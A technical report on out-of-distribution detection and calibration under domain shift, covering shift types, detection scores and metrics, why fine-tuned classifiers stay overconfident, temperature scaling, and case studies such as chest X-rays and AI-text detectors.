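# Out-of-distribution detection under domain shift, and its use for finding where fine-tuned models are uncertain

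## What domain shift is and what a detector measures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the machine learning task of recognising inputs that differ from a model's training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, dates the term to 2017. OOD detection is useful because a classifier returns an answer and a probability for any input in the right format, and the probability can be high even when nothing in the training data is relevant to the input.

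A domain shift is a change in the source, style or topic of a model's inputs while the task and labels stay the same. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) uses the example of film reviews from IMDB and book reviews from GoodReads. Developers might train a classifier to label the film reviews as positive or negative, then run it on the book reviews. Words that express a reviewer's opinion, such as "best" and "beautifully", appear on both sites, but "book" replaces "movie".

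Domain shift lowers accuracy by very different amounts, and sometimes accuracy rises. Arora and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on one dataset and tested it on another. A version trained on IMDB reviews scored 95.5% on IMDB and 89.2% on SST-2, a set of short passages from film reviews. A version trained on SST-2 scored 0.6 points higher on Yelp business reviews than on SST-2. The results varied more in natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained on the SNLI dataset scored 90.1% on SNLI and 67.5% on another dataset, RTE, while a model trained on RTE scored 6.9 points higher on SNLI than on RTE. A difference between two datasets is therefore a poor guide to how many extra errors to expect, and a detector that finds the difference does not necessarily find the errors.

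### Kinds of shift

Write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for its label. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the probability of meeting each combination of the two, for instance a review containing "dull" together with the label "negative". It factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

Training looks for a classifier with a low average loss on a sample from $P_{\text{train}}(X,Y)$. With enough examples, that average approaches the expected loss on new data, provided the new data follow the same joint distribution. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines the absence of shift as equality of the two joint distributions. When they differ, low training loss doesn't guarantee low loss in deployment, and it matters which factor of the joint distribution has changed.

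Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes, so $P_{\text{train}}(X) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(X)$, but the relation of input to label, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. The density ratio $P_{\text{deploy}}(x)/P_{\text{train}}(x)$ measures the change at each input. The move from films to books is only roughly a covariate shift, because some words change sentiment between domains. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a plot but criticism of a car's steering.

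*Label shift* means that $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. Suppose 50% of film reviews and 80% of book reviews are positive, and that satisfied customers write the same way on both sites, as do dissatisfied customers. A bland review that either group is equally likely to write has a 0.5 probability of being positive on the film site and, by Bayes' rule, a 0.8 probability on the book site. A classifier trained on film reviews will still give it about 0.5 on the book site.

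*Concept shift* is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, so that the same input calls for a different answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which team Messi plays for. A model trained before 2023 may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami.

*Semantic shift* introduces classes that were absent from training. For some class $y$, $P_{\text{train}}(y) = 0$ and $P_{\text{deploy}}(y) > 0$. For example, when a dialogue system built to book flights receives a request for a meal voucher, every label it can give is wrong. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) formalise this in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*: training has classes $1$ to $K$, and testing adds a class $K+1$ for everything new. A good detector must recognise the extra class without making classification of the first $K$ less accurate.

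Papers use these terms differently. Tamang and colleagues define semantic shift as any change in $P(Y \mid X)$, which merges it with concept shift. Yang, Zhou and colleagues treat it as a change in $P(Y)$ and write "semantic (label) shift", although label shift in the sense above doesn't require a new class. When comparing papers, it is safer to rely on how the test sets were built than on the name given to the shift.

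### Background and semantic features

Arora and colleagues offer a scheme that suits text better than the bare factors do. They assume that any representation $\phi(x)$ of an input divides into two independent parts, semantic features $\phi_s(x)$ and background features $\phi_b(x)$:

$$\phi(x) = [\phi_s(x);\ \phi_b(x)], \qquad p(x) = p(\phi_s(x))\,p(\phi_b(x))$$

Background features are independent of the label, so $p(\phi_b(x) \mid y) = p(\phi_b(x))$, while semantic features depend on it, so $p(\phi_s(x) \mid y) \neq p(\phi_s(x))$. In the film example, "beautifully" is a semantic feature and "movie" is a background feature. In this scheme, domain shift is a shift in the background features.

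The scheme has a consequence for detection. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_b(x) \mid y)\,p(\phi_s(x) \mid y)\,p(y) \propto p(\phi_s(x) \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The background term is the same for every label, so it cancels, and an ideal classifier would give identical probabilities to "a beautiful movie" and "a beautiful book". This is good for accuracy, but it also means that a pure background shift does not change the ideal classifier's probabilities. Measuring $p(x)$, the probability of the text itself, can still detect the shift. Real classifiers' probabilities do depend partly on the background.

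The independence assumption is strong. If horror films in the training set happen to get harsh reviews, then "zombie" predicts the label there and counts as a semantic feature under the definition. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that both shifts can occur together, and they classify each pair of datasets by the more prominent one. They also use "semantic shift" for more than new classes. One of their test sets consists of IMDB reviews that people edited as little as possible to reverse the sentiment. The two labels are unchanged, but words are no longer associated with them in the same way.

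### What counts as in-distribution

Most text classifiers now start life as general language models. In pre-training, the model learns from very large amounts of unlabelled text, typically by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller dataset for one task, such as labelled film reviews. Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, so many use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

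$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, set both $r$ and $\alpha$ to 16 when they fine-tuned the LLaMA language models. In the smallest, 7-billion-parameter model, each adapted matrix is 4,096 by 4,096. It has about 16.8 million frozen weights, and its correction has 131,072 trainable weights, less than 1% as many.

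A fine-tuned model is trained first on pre-training data and then on fine-tuning data, so "in-distribution" (ID) can refer to either. For example, a large language model's pre-training text almost certainly includes book reviews, so GoodReads is similar to some of that text but differs from the film reviews used for fine-tuning. Here ID means drawn from the distribution of the fine-tuning data. Liu and colleagues also define ID relative to the labelled training set.

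Whether a detector should flag a book review is a separate question from what kind of shift it is. Yang, Zhou and colleagues report that most of the field wants detectors to catch only new classes, because the labels still apply under covariate shift and researchers expect a good classifier to handle it. The exceptions are high-risk work such as medical imaging, and privacy-sensitive uses, where refusing anything unlike the training data can be the right policy. Xu and Ding (2024), in *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reserve the term OOD detection for semantic shift and place covariate shift under anomaly detection.

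Benchmarks have built these choices into their scoring. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), an image benchmark, includes a "full-spectrum" setting that counts covariate-shifted inputs as ID. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) contrasts new-class detection, which counts all such inputs as ID, with failure detection, which counts only the correctly classified ones as ID. Suppose a detector flags all 100 book reviews in a set, and the classifier got 90 of them right. In a test of where each text came from, all 100 flags are correct. In the full-spectrum setting they are all false alarms, and in failure detection 10 are hits and 90 are false alarms. Someone who wants to know when to distrust the classifier needs the failure-detection count.

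Studies also group OOD inputs by their distance from the reference data. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the reference data and far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it, but studies draw the line in different places. Liu and colleagues count text as near-OOD when it comes from the same domain but belongs to new classes, such as a question about an account balance when the reference data are requests to transfer money. Their far-OOD text comes from another domain, such as factual questions set against film reviews. *OpenOOD* (2022), an earlier version of the image benchmark, builds its near sets from semantic shift alone and adds an obvious change of style for the far ones. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023) uses news articles as its reference data. Its near group contains both unseen news categories and tweets on similar topics, its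 far group contains reviews, and a third group includes languages other than English. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026) uses four grades of distance, and the last consists of machine-generated gibberish.

Film reviews and book reviews with the same two labels are near-OOD to each other in the ordinary sense, but they fit neither of Liu and colleagues' groups. When they used SST-2 as the reference set, they excluded IMDB from the OOD data because both are sentiment datasets. High far-OOD results of this kind are therefore not evidence of how well a detector handles a mild domain shift.

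### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector consists of an OOD score and a threshold. Each input gets a numerical score, which may come from the classifier's probabilities, its internal representations or the disagreement among several models. In this report, a higher score means a more anomalous input, but some authors, including Arora and colleagues, use lower scores for more anomalous inputs. Developers can set the threshold without any OOD data. For a classifier trained on film reviews, they can score reviews held out from training and pick the value below which, say, 95% of the scores fall.

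Take ten invented scores:

| Source | OOD scores |
|---|---|
| Film reviews (ID) | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.60 |
| Book reviews (OOD) | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Pairing each of the five book reviews with each of the five film reviews gives 25 pairs. The book reviews at 0.30 and 0.50 each score higher than four film reviews, and the other three score higher than all five. The book review therefore scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 23/25 = 0.92, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

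FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only five film reviews, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be just above 0.60. Two of the five book reviews then pass, and FPR95 is 40%. If the single odd film review had scored 0.28 instead of 0.60, FPR95 would be zero. The measure therefore depends heavily on the most unusual few per cent of the reference data.

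Arora and colleagues use the opposite convention. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs, then report the share of ID inputs it wrongly flags, which they call FAR95, for false alarm rate. On the ten scores, catching every book review means flagging everything from 0.30 up, including one of the five film reviews, or 20%. Liu and colleagues use a nearly identical name, FAR@95, but they treat OOD as the negative class, so their measure follows the first convention and gives 40% on these scores. Lang and colleagues' survey also follows the first convention, under the name FPR@N. AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive.

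Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 deployment inputs are OOD, and a detector with an FPR95 of 40% runs at its 95% threshold. It catches 60 of the 100 but also flags 495 (5%) of the other 9,900, so about one flag in nine is correct. For unbalanced cases like this, Lang and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve, which accounts for the share of flags that are correct.

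Whether the classifier's own probabilities deserve belief is a separate matter. Confidence is the probability the classifier gives to its top class, and calibration is the agreement between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, took from earlier work. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, compares accuracy with mean confidence in each bin, and averages the differences:

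$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The weight $|B_m|/n$ keeps a bin with a handful of predictions from dominating the total, a point that *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives as the reason for preferring ECE to an unweighted sum. For 100 invented book reviews:

| Mean confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Difference |
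|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.125. Average confidence over all 100 reviews is 0.835 and accuracy is 0.75, so the uncertainty gap, the amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy, is 0.085. The gap is smaller than the ECE because the classifier is underconfident in the first bin, which offsets some of the overconfidence in the others. If all 100 predictions were in a single bin, the ECE would also be 0.085. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) identifies this dependence on the number of bins as the weakness of all such measures.

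A low ECE does not help identify which predictions are wrong. A classifier that is right 75% of the time and reports 0.75 for every input has an ECE of zero, but its confidence cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Calculating ECE also requires true labels, which developers seldom have for new data, while an OOD score can be calculated without them.

### Kinds of uncertainty

A classifier can be unsure for reasons that call for different remedies. Some reviews are ambiguous ("Well, that was certainly a film"), and some carry the wrong label because the writer clicked the wrong star. This is data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, and more training examples of the same sort will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data, and more data could reduce it. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural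 Networks*, use the term more broadly, as another name for model uncertainty, which for them also covers a badly chosen architecture or training procedure. They write the two sources as factors in one integral over the model's weights $\theta$, given training data $D$:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid D)\; d\theta$$

The first factor is the prediction made by one set of weights, and its spread over the labels represents data uncertainty. The second describes the range of weights consistent with the training data. A single fine-tuned model has one value of $\theta$, so its probabilities reflect only the first factor. They can be concentrated on one label for an input even when equally good models would make different predictions.

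Gawlikowski and colleagues also divide uncertainty by where the input comes from. In-domain uncertainty concerns inputs from the training distribution, and it can come from both the data and the model. Domain-shift uncertainty concerns inputs from a shifted version of that distribution, such as a blurred photograph of a dog given to a network that learned cats and dogs from sharp ones. Out-of-domain uncertainty arises when the same network is given a photograph of a bird. The network can still extract something relevant from the blurred dog, and training on blurred pictures would help, but neither of its labels is right for the bird. The book review is like the blurred dog, and the request for a meal voucher is like the bird. The boundary between the two kinds of input is a matter of degree, and nothing in an incoming text shows which side it falls on.

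### How surveys sort the methods

The main surveys classify detection methods by different criteria. Lang and colleagues group them by the data developers have, which may be both OOD and ID examples, only labelled ID data, or only unlabelled ID data. Most research falls in the second group, which they divide into scores based on the model's outputs, its internal features, and ensembles of models. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish "training-driven" methods, which intervene in training, from "training-agnostic" methods, which work on a finished model, and put methods built on large pre-trained models in a separate category. Xu and Ding sort methods by whether the large language model judges the inputs itself or helps detection by generating extra data and explanations. A team with labelled film reviews, no book reviews and no wish to retrain its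 classifier would look in Lang and colleagues' second group and among Lu and colleagues' training-agnostic methods.

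## Why a fine-tuned model stays confident when the data shift slightly

In an invented example, developers fine-tune a classifier on film reviews. On held-out film reviews, its accuracy is 95% and its average confidence is 96%. On book reviews, its accuracy drops to 85%, but its average confidence drops only to 94%. The uncertainty gap, average confidence minus accuracy, grows from 1 percentage point to 9. Based on its confidence, we would expect 6 errors per 100 book reviews, but it makes 15.

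The average can hide a far worse gap in one subgroup. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 book reviews are about poetry, where critics often use "bleak" and "difficult" as praise:

| Book reviews | Number | Correct | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 100 | 40 | 40% | 93.0% | 53.0 |
| Everything else | 900 | 810 | 90% | 94.1% | 4.1 |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 85% | 94.0% | 9.0 |

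The classifier does worse than chance on poetry reviews, but its confidence is only about one point lower on them than elsewhere. Developers who check it by labeling 50 random book reviews will see about five on poetry, which is too few to reveal the problem reliably.

### Confidence rises after accuracy stops

Developers usually fine-tune a classifier by minimising cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. Before it produces probabilities, a classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each label. With two labels, let $m$ be the margin by which the correct label's logit exceeds the other. Then

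$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{d\,\text{loss}}{dm} = -(1-p)$$

The classifier's answer is right once the margin $m$ is above zero, but the slope of the loss never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margin. Raising the probability $p$ of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing any answer. Once the classifier gets every training example right, doubling its output weights lowers the loss further, but also doubles the margin on every other input. Without the classifier learning anything about books, its margin on a book review can rise from 1.5 (82% confidence) to 3 (95% confidence).

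Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked this process in image classifiers and in the language model Llama3-8B. In each case, expected calibration error (ECE) on held-out home data reached its minimum early in training, then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. One image network had its lowest ECE after 60 passes through the training data and its highest accuracy after 200. By the end of training, the network was almost as confident on the training examples it had still been unsure about at pass 60 as it was on the rest.

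A large language model can reach this stage quickly, because it already gets much of the fine-tuning data right. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tested the effect of this prior knowledge on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They sampled Llama3-8B's answers before fine-tuning to sort the questions into known and unknown, then built six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known. Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose, on OpenBookQA and two other datasets. With only known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps while confidence kept climbing. With only unknown questions, the two rose together, and confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.77 at step 600).

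Known questions are probably also easier, so the experiment doesn't fully separate familiarity from difficulty. Deleting known data does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed 25% of it, calibration improved on one dataset and worsened on another. They had more success with a penalty that restrains confidence only on known examples, one version of which cut ECE on OpenBookQA from 11.2% to 2.5%.

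### Directions the training data leave out

Cross-entropy explains why confidence is high. A separate argument concerns why errors increase on shifted inputs. If the film reviews never vary in some respect, the training loss is the same whatever the classifier does with that kind of variation, so training can't correct a mistake there. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, worked out the consequences in a linear model:

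$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

The matrix $B$ turns an input with $d$ coordinates into $k$ features, and the output layer $v$ combines the features into a prediction. Pre-training supplies a good starting value $B_0$, while $v$ starts at random or at zero. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds their correct outputs, the squared-error loss has this gradient with respect to $B$:

$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

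If the training inputs have no component along a direction $u$, then $Xu = 0$. It follows that $(\nabla_B L)\,u = 0$, so fine-tuning leaves the features $Bu$ unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the features only along directions that the training inputs span, and it fits $v$ to those changed features.

As an invented example of the mismatch, suppose the true output and the single pre-trained feature are both $x_1 + x_2$, so the ideal output weight $v$ is 1. Every training input has $x_2 = 0$. If $v$ starts at 0 and all the weights are trained in very small steps, $v$ and the feature's weight on $x_1$ grow until their product is 1 and the training error is zero. At that point $v$ is 0.79 and the weight on $x_1$ is 1.27. The weight on $x_2$ is still 1, so the model predicts 0.79 for the input $(0, 1)$ instead of 1. If $v$ starts at 2, it ends at 1.82, and the prediction is 1.82. Training only $v$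 brings it to exactly 1, which makes the prediction correct for every input.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general lower bound on the shifted error $L_{\text{ood}}$ of full fine-tuning:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\geq\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^{\perp})}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

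Here $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is positive when the shifted inputs vary in every direction. The cosine measures the overlap between the pre-trained features' subspace $R_0$ and $S^\perp$, the directions absent from the training data. The term $\varphi$ measures how poorly the initial output layer matches the ideal one. The ideal model's overall weight vector is $w_\star$, and $\epsilon$ is the error in the pre-trained features. The bound holds at every moment of training, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. The bound is uninformative when $\epsilon$ is large, because fine-tuning has little to distort when the features are already poor.

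The remedy follows from $\varphi$: train the output layer first with the features frozen, then train everything. By the second stage the output layer already fits, so the features need to move much less. Kumar and colleagues compared the three procedures on ten image shifts. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with two of the shifts shown separately:

| Procedure | Home data | Average of ten shifts | CIFAR-10.1 | DomainNet |
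|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train everything | 85.1 | 59.3 | 92.3 | 55.5 |
| Train the output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 82.7 | 79.7 |
| Output layer first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 | 93.5 | 80.7 |

Feature distortion mainly explains errors under large shifts, such as in DomainNet, where a classifier trained on sketches is tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. It is a weak explanation for errors under slight shifts. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are near-copies of their training datasets, collected by almost the same procedures, and on both, full fine-tuning beat training the output layer alone. The real networks also departed from the linear model. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of shifted images 89% as far as those of images from the training distribution, whereas in the linear model, features along directions unseen in training do not move.

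Later researchers disagreed about whether fine-tuning damages a model's features or only leaves its output layer poorly fitted to the new domain. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Protection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested this with CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and their captions. At successive points in fine-tuning, they froze the features and trained a new output layer on the shifted domain. Accuracy still fell as fine-tuning went on, so the features had lost useful information. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raised accuracy there from 68.3% to 81.5% but lowered the average over five shifted versions from 58.3% to 53.8%, though accuracy rose by 9 points on ImageNetV2, the version closest to the original. A weighted average of the fine-tuned weights (40%) and the original ones (60%) gave 80.5% on ImageNet and 63.5% on the shifted sets. LoRA did better than full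 fine-tuning on the shifted ImageNet sets but slightly worse on DomainNet's shifted sets.

These experiments measured accuracy, not confidence, so their link to the uncertainty gap is an inference. A linear output layer turns a strong feature into a large margin even when the rest of the input is unfamiliar. For example, a book review containing "beautifully" still activates features that training gave large output weights, and the training loss never penalised large margins on book reviews.

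### Temperature scaling

The standard correction for overconfidence divides every logit by one number, the temperature $T$:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(z/T)$$

Here $z$ is the vector of logits and softmax converts it to probabilities. Guo and colleagues popularised the method in their 2017 work on calibration. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out labelled data. A value above 1 lowers confidence and a value below 1 raises it. The top class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

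A temperature fitted on home data corrects the home gap, which may be much smaller than the gap after a shift. In the film and book example, assume that every prediction on a site has the same confidence. Lowering confidence on film reviews from 96% to 95% takes a temperature of 1.08. The same temperature lowers confidence on book reviews from 94% to 92.7%, leaving a gap of 7.7 points. Closing that gap would take a temperature of about 1.59, but developers can't work that out without labelled book reviews.

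Wang and colleagues fitted a temperature on OpenBookQA and applied it to the same fine-tuned Llama3-8B on other multiple-choice questions:

| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with home temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (home) | 84.8% | 11.2% | 9.9% |
| ARC-Easy, school science | 84.1% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| ARC-Challenge, harder science | 79.1% | 18.0% | 15.9% |
| History | 77.6% | 19.2% | 17.4% |
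| Psychology | 73.5% | 23.4% | 21.3% |

Temperature scaling helped little even on in-distribution data, so this is only weak evidence that the shift made it fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) provides better evidence from satellite images. Temperature scaling improved calibration on clear images, but on cloudy ones the average ECE of one group of models went from 0.400 to 0.403. Those models had frozen features, so the result does not directly apply to full fine-tuning. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) also notes that a temperature tuned on labelled source data often fails to transfer.

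One partial fix needs no labels from the new domain. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) fitted the temperature on data that included photographs of textures unrelated to any of their tasks. A set of these photographs about a tenth the size of the original domain's calibration data worked well. Across eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of medical scanner, this improved calibration after the shift. It often made calibration worse on the original domain, and it tended to be harmful when they averaged several models.

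Some of the rise in ECE in Wang and colleagues' table reflects harder questions. Their model's ECE on ARC-Challenge was 18.0% after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, and still 16.5% after fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge itself. Xie and colleagues got a similar result with Llama3-8B. The model fine-tuned on ARC-Easy had an ECE of 6.5% on ARC-Easy and 18.3% on ARC-Challenge, but a version fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge still had 17.2% there. Comparing ECE on the original and shifted datasets therefore overstates the effect of the shift unless the comparison includes a model trained on the second dataset. The ARC-Easy model's ECE was 6.7% on SciQ, another science dataset, and 25.4% on the everyday questions of CommonsenseQA. Xie and colleagues reduced the CommonsenseQA figure to 12.5% by tying the final model's predictions to those of an early, better-calibrated version.

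### Chest X-rays from another hospital

In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a medical model that takes images and text, on yes-or-no questions about whether a chest X-ray showed a given finding. They compared the original model with two LoRA versions, one adapting all 34 layers and the other only layers 15 to 19. The in-distribution data came from MIMIC-CXR, a US hospital collection, and the shifted data came from PadChest, a Spanish one.

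| Model | MIMIC accuracy | MIMIC ECE | PadChest accuracy | PadChest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7% | 14.5% | 78.7% | 15.9% |
| LoRA, all layers | 84.2% | 12.9% | 66.2% | 26.9% |
| LoRA, five layers | 80.6% | 10.9% | 91.4% | 11.1% |
| Five layers, with temperature | 82.0% | 9.6% | 91.0% | 3.6% |
| Average of five such adapters | 85.7% | 9.2% | 72.6% | 7.8% |

On data from the home hospital, the all-layer version looked about as accurate as the original and slightly better calibrated. At the other hospital, its ECE was 11 points worse than the original's, and a third of its answers were wrong. Its average cross-entropy there was 1.15, while answering "50%" to everything would have scored 0.69, so many of the errors must have been confident. The five-layer version did better at the other hospital than at home. It was right 91.4% of the time, so it could be overconfident by at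 most 8.6 points on average, and its ECE of 11.1% must include some underconfidence.

Temperature scaling's excellent 3.6% in the PadChest column comes from a temperature that Sadanandan and Behzadan fitted on 15% of the PadChest questions and tested on the rest. It shows what a team can achieve with labels from the new hospital, but not that a temperature fitted on the original hospital's data would still work there.

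Averaging the predictions of five adapters that differed only in their random seed gave the best accuracy on MIMIC but poor accuracy on PadChest. The individual adapters' accuracy on PadChest ranged from 52% to 92%, and the average was less accurate than the best of them. The average made three times as many errors as the single adapter but had a lower ECE, so a team choosing by ECE alone would have picked the worse model.

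Confidence can also rank answers well by how likely they are to be correct, even when it is too high or too low overall. One measure of uncertainty is predictive entropy, which for a yes-or-no answer is highest when the probability is near 50%. A single adapter's entropy separated its PadChest errors from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.862. If the model withheld its least certain answers, it could answer 88.5% of the questions with an error rate of 5%. Entropy also predicted which answers would change when someone reworded the question (AUROC 0.823). The study covers one pair of hospitals and only 196 MIMIC questions, so small differences in the MIMIC columns mean little.

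### Detectors of AI-written text

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to tell human writing from machine writing. They trained it on nine of the ten text domains in the MAGE benchmark and tested it on the tenth, holding out each domain in turn. The same set of AI systems wrote the machine texts in training and testing, so the shift was in topic and style.

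The detector gave 99.4% of 10,000 test texts, half of them human-written, a probability within 0.05 of zero or one. Only 69% of those near-certain predictions were correct, so confidence exceeded accuracy by at least 26 points. Nearly all of the confident errors came from 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts, which the detector gave at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. As with the poetry reviews, the overall figure hides a group, here the human texts, that the classifier gets wrong more often than right.

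The usual summary score, AUROC, averaged 0.934 across the ten domains for telling machine texts from human ones, which obscured the problem. AUROC can be that high because it depends only on the order of the scores, so a human text at 0.97 still ranks correctly below a machine text at 0.99. When Shen and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of human texts were flagged as machine-written, the detector caught an average of 59% of machine texts, compared with 80% in a test on in-domain data. The share ranged from 87% on posts from an online debating forum to 27% on news summaries. Adapting the detector with ten labelled human texts and ten labelled machine texts from the new domain, then combining it with the original, raised the average to 69%.

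### When fine-tuning does not widen the gap

Fine-tuning doesn't always harm confidence scores. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers 216 combinations of model, task and score in translation, question answering and mathematics. Fine-tuning made the score worse in 112 combinations (43 with statistical significance) and better in 104 (47 with statistical significance). The paper measures how well confidence ranks outputs by quality, not ECE, so a score could improve on this measure and still be too high.

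Results for calibration itself are also mixed. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) evaluates the confidence that models state in words with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. In one setting, standard fine-tuning worsened the score by 14.7 points, compared with 9.1 points for a learning rate that adapts to the loss. *HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning of RoBERTa on in-distribution data. Relative to full fine-tuning, LoRA halved expected calibration error (ECE) on a question-answering task, from 0.072 to 0.036, but raised it from 0.035 to 0.046 on SST-2's film reviews.

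In image classification, Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pre-trained models were better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, on both in-distribution and shifted data. The comparison did not include the pre-trained models before fine-tuning, so it is stronger evidence that pre-training helps calibration than that fine-tuning does not harm it.

Domain shift can lower expected calibration error (ECE). In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that several newer image models are underconfident on in-distribution data. Shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in both older and newer models. The older models were already overconfident, so their ECE on ImageNetV2 rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The newer models' confidence started below their accuracy, so the shift brought the two closer together and ECE fell by 0.022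 to 0.037. Temperature scaling can undo this improvement. For an underconfident model, a temperature fitted on in-distribution data raises confidence, and on badly corrupted images it left one of the newer models, EVA, with a higher ECE than no correction.

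## Scores from the model's probabilities

The OOD scores that need the least extra computation use values the model already produces. A fine-tuned classifier assigns each input a logit and a probability for every label, and a language model assigns a probability to the text itself. Label probabilities are better for detecting new classes and text probabilities for detecting a change of source, style or topic, but neither directly measures whether the classifier's answer is wrong.

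### Confidence, entropy and energy

Suppose a classifier has $K$ labels, with logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ and softmax probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$. Three common scores are

$$\text{MSP} = \max_k p_k, \qquad H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k, \qquad E = -T\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}$$

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the classifier's confidence, so a low value suggests an OOD input. The entropy $H$ is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the labels. The energy $E$ is computed from the logits instead of the probabilities. *CATCHFed* (2025), a paper on training with few labels, gives 1 as the usual setting for the temperature $T$ and treats low energy as a sign that an input is close to the training data.

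Take three invented book reviews:

| Review | Logits (positive, negative) | MSP | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0, 1.0 | 0.953 | 0.191 | −4.05 |
| B | 1.0, −2.0 | 0.953 | 0.191 | −1.05 |
| C | 2.5, 2.0 | 0.622 | 0.663 | −2.97 |

A and B have the same margin between their logits, so their probabilities are identical. C is the most anomalous review by MSP and entropy, but B is the most anomalous by energy because its logits are low overall. MSP and entropy always produce the same ranking with two labels, but they can differ with three. For example, probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

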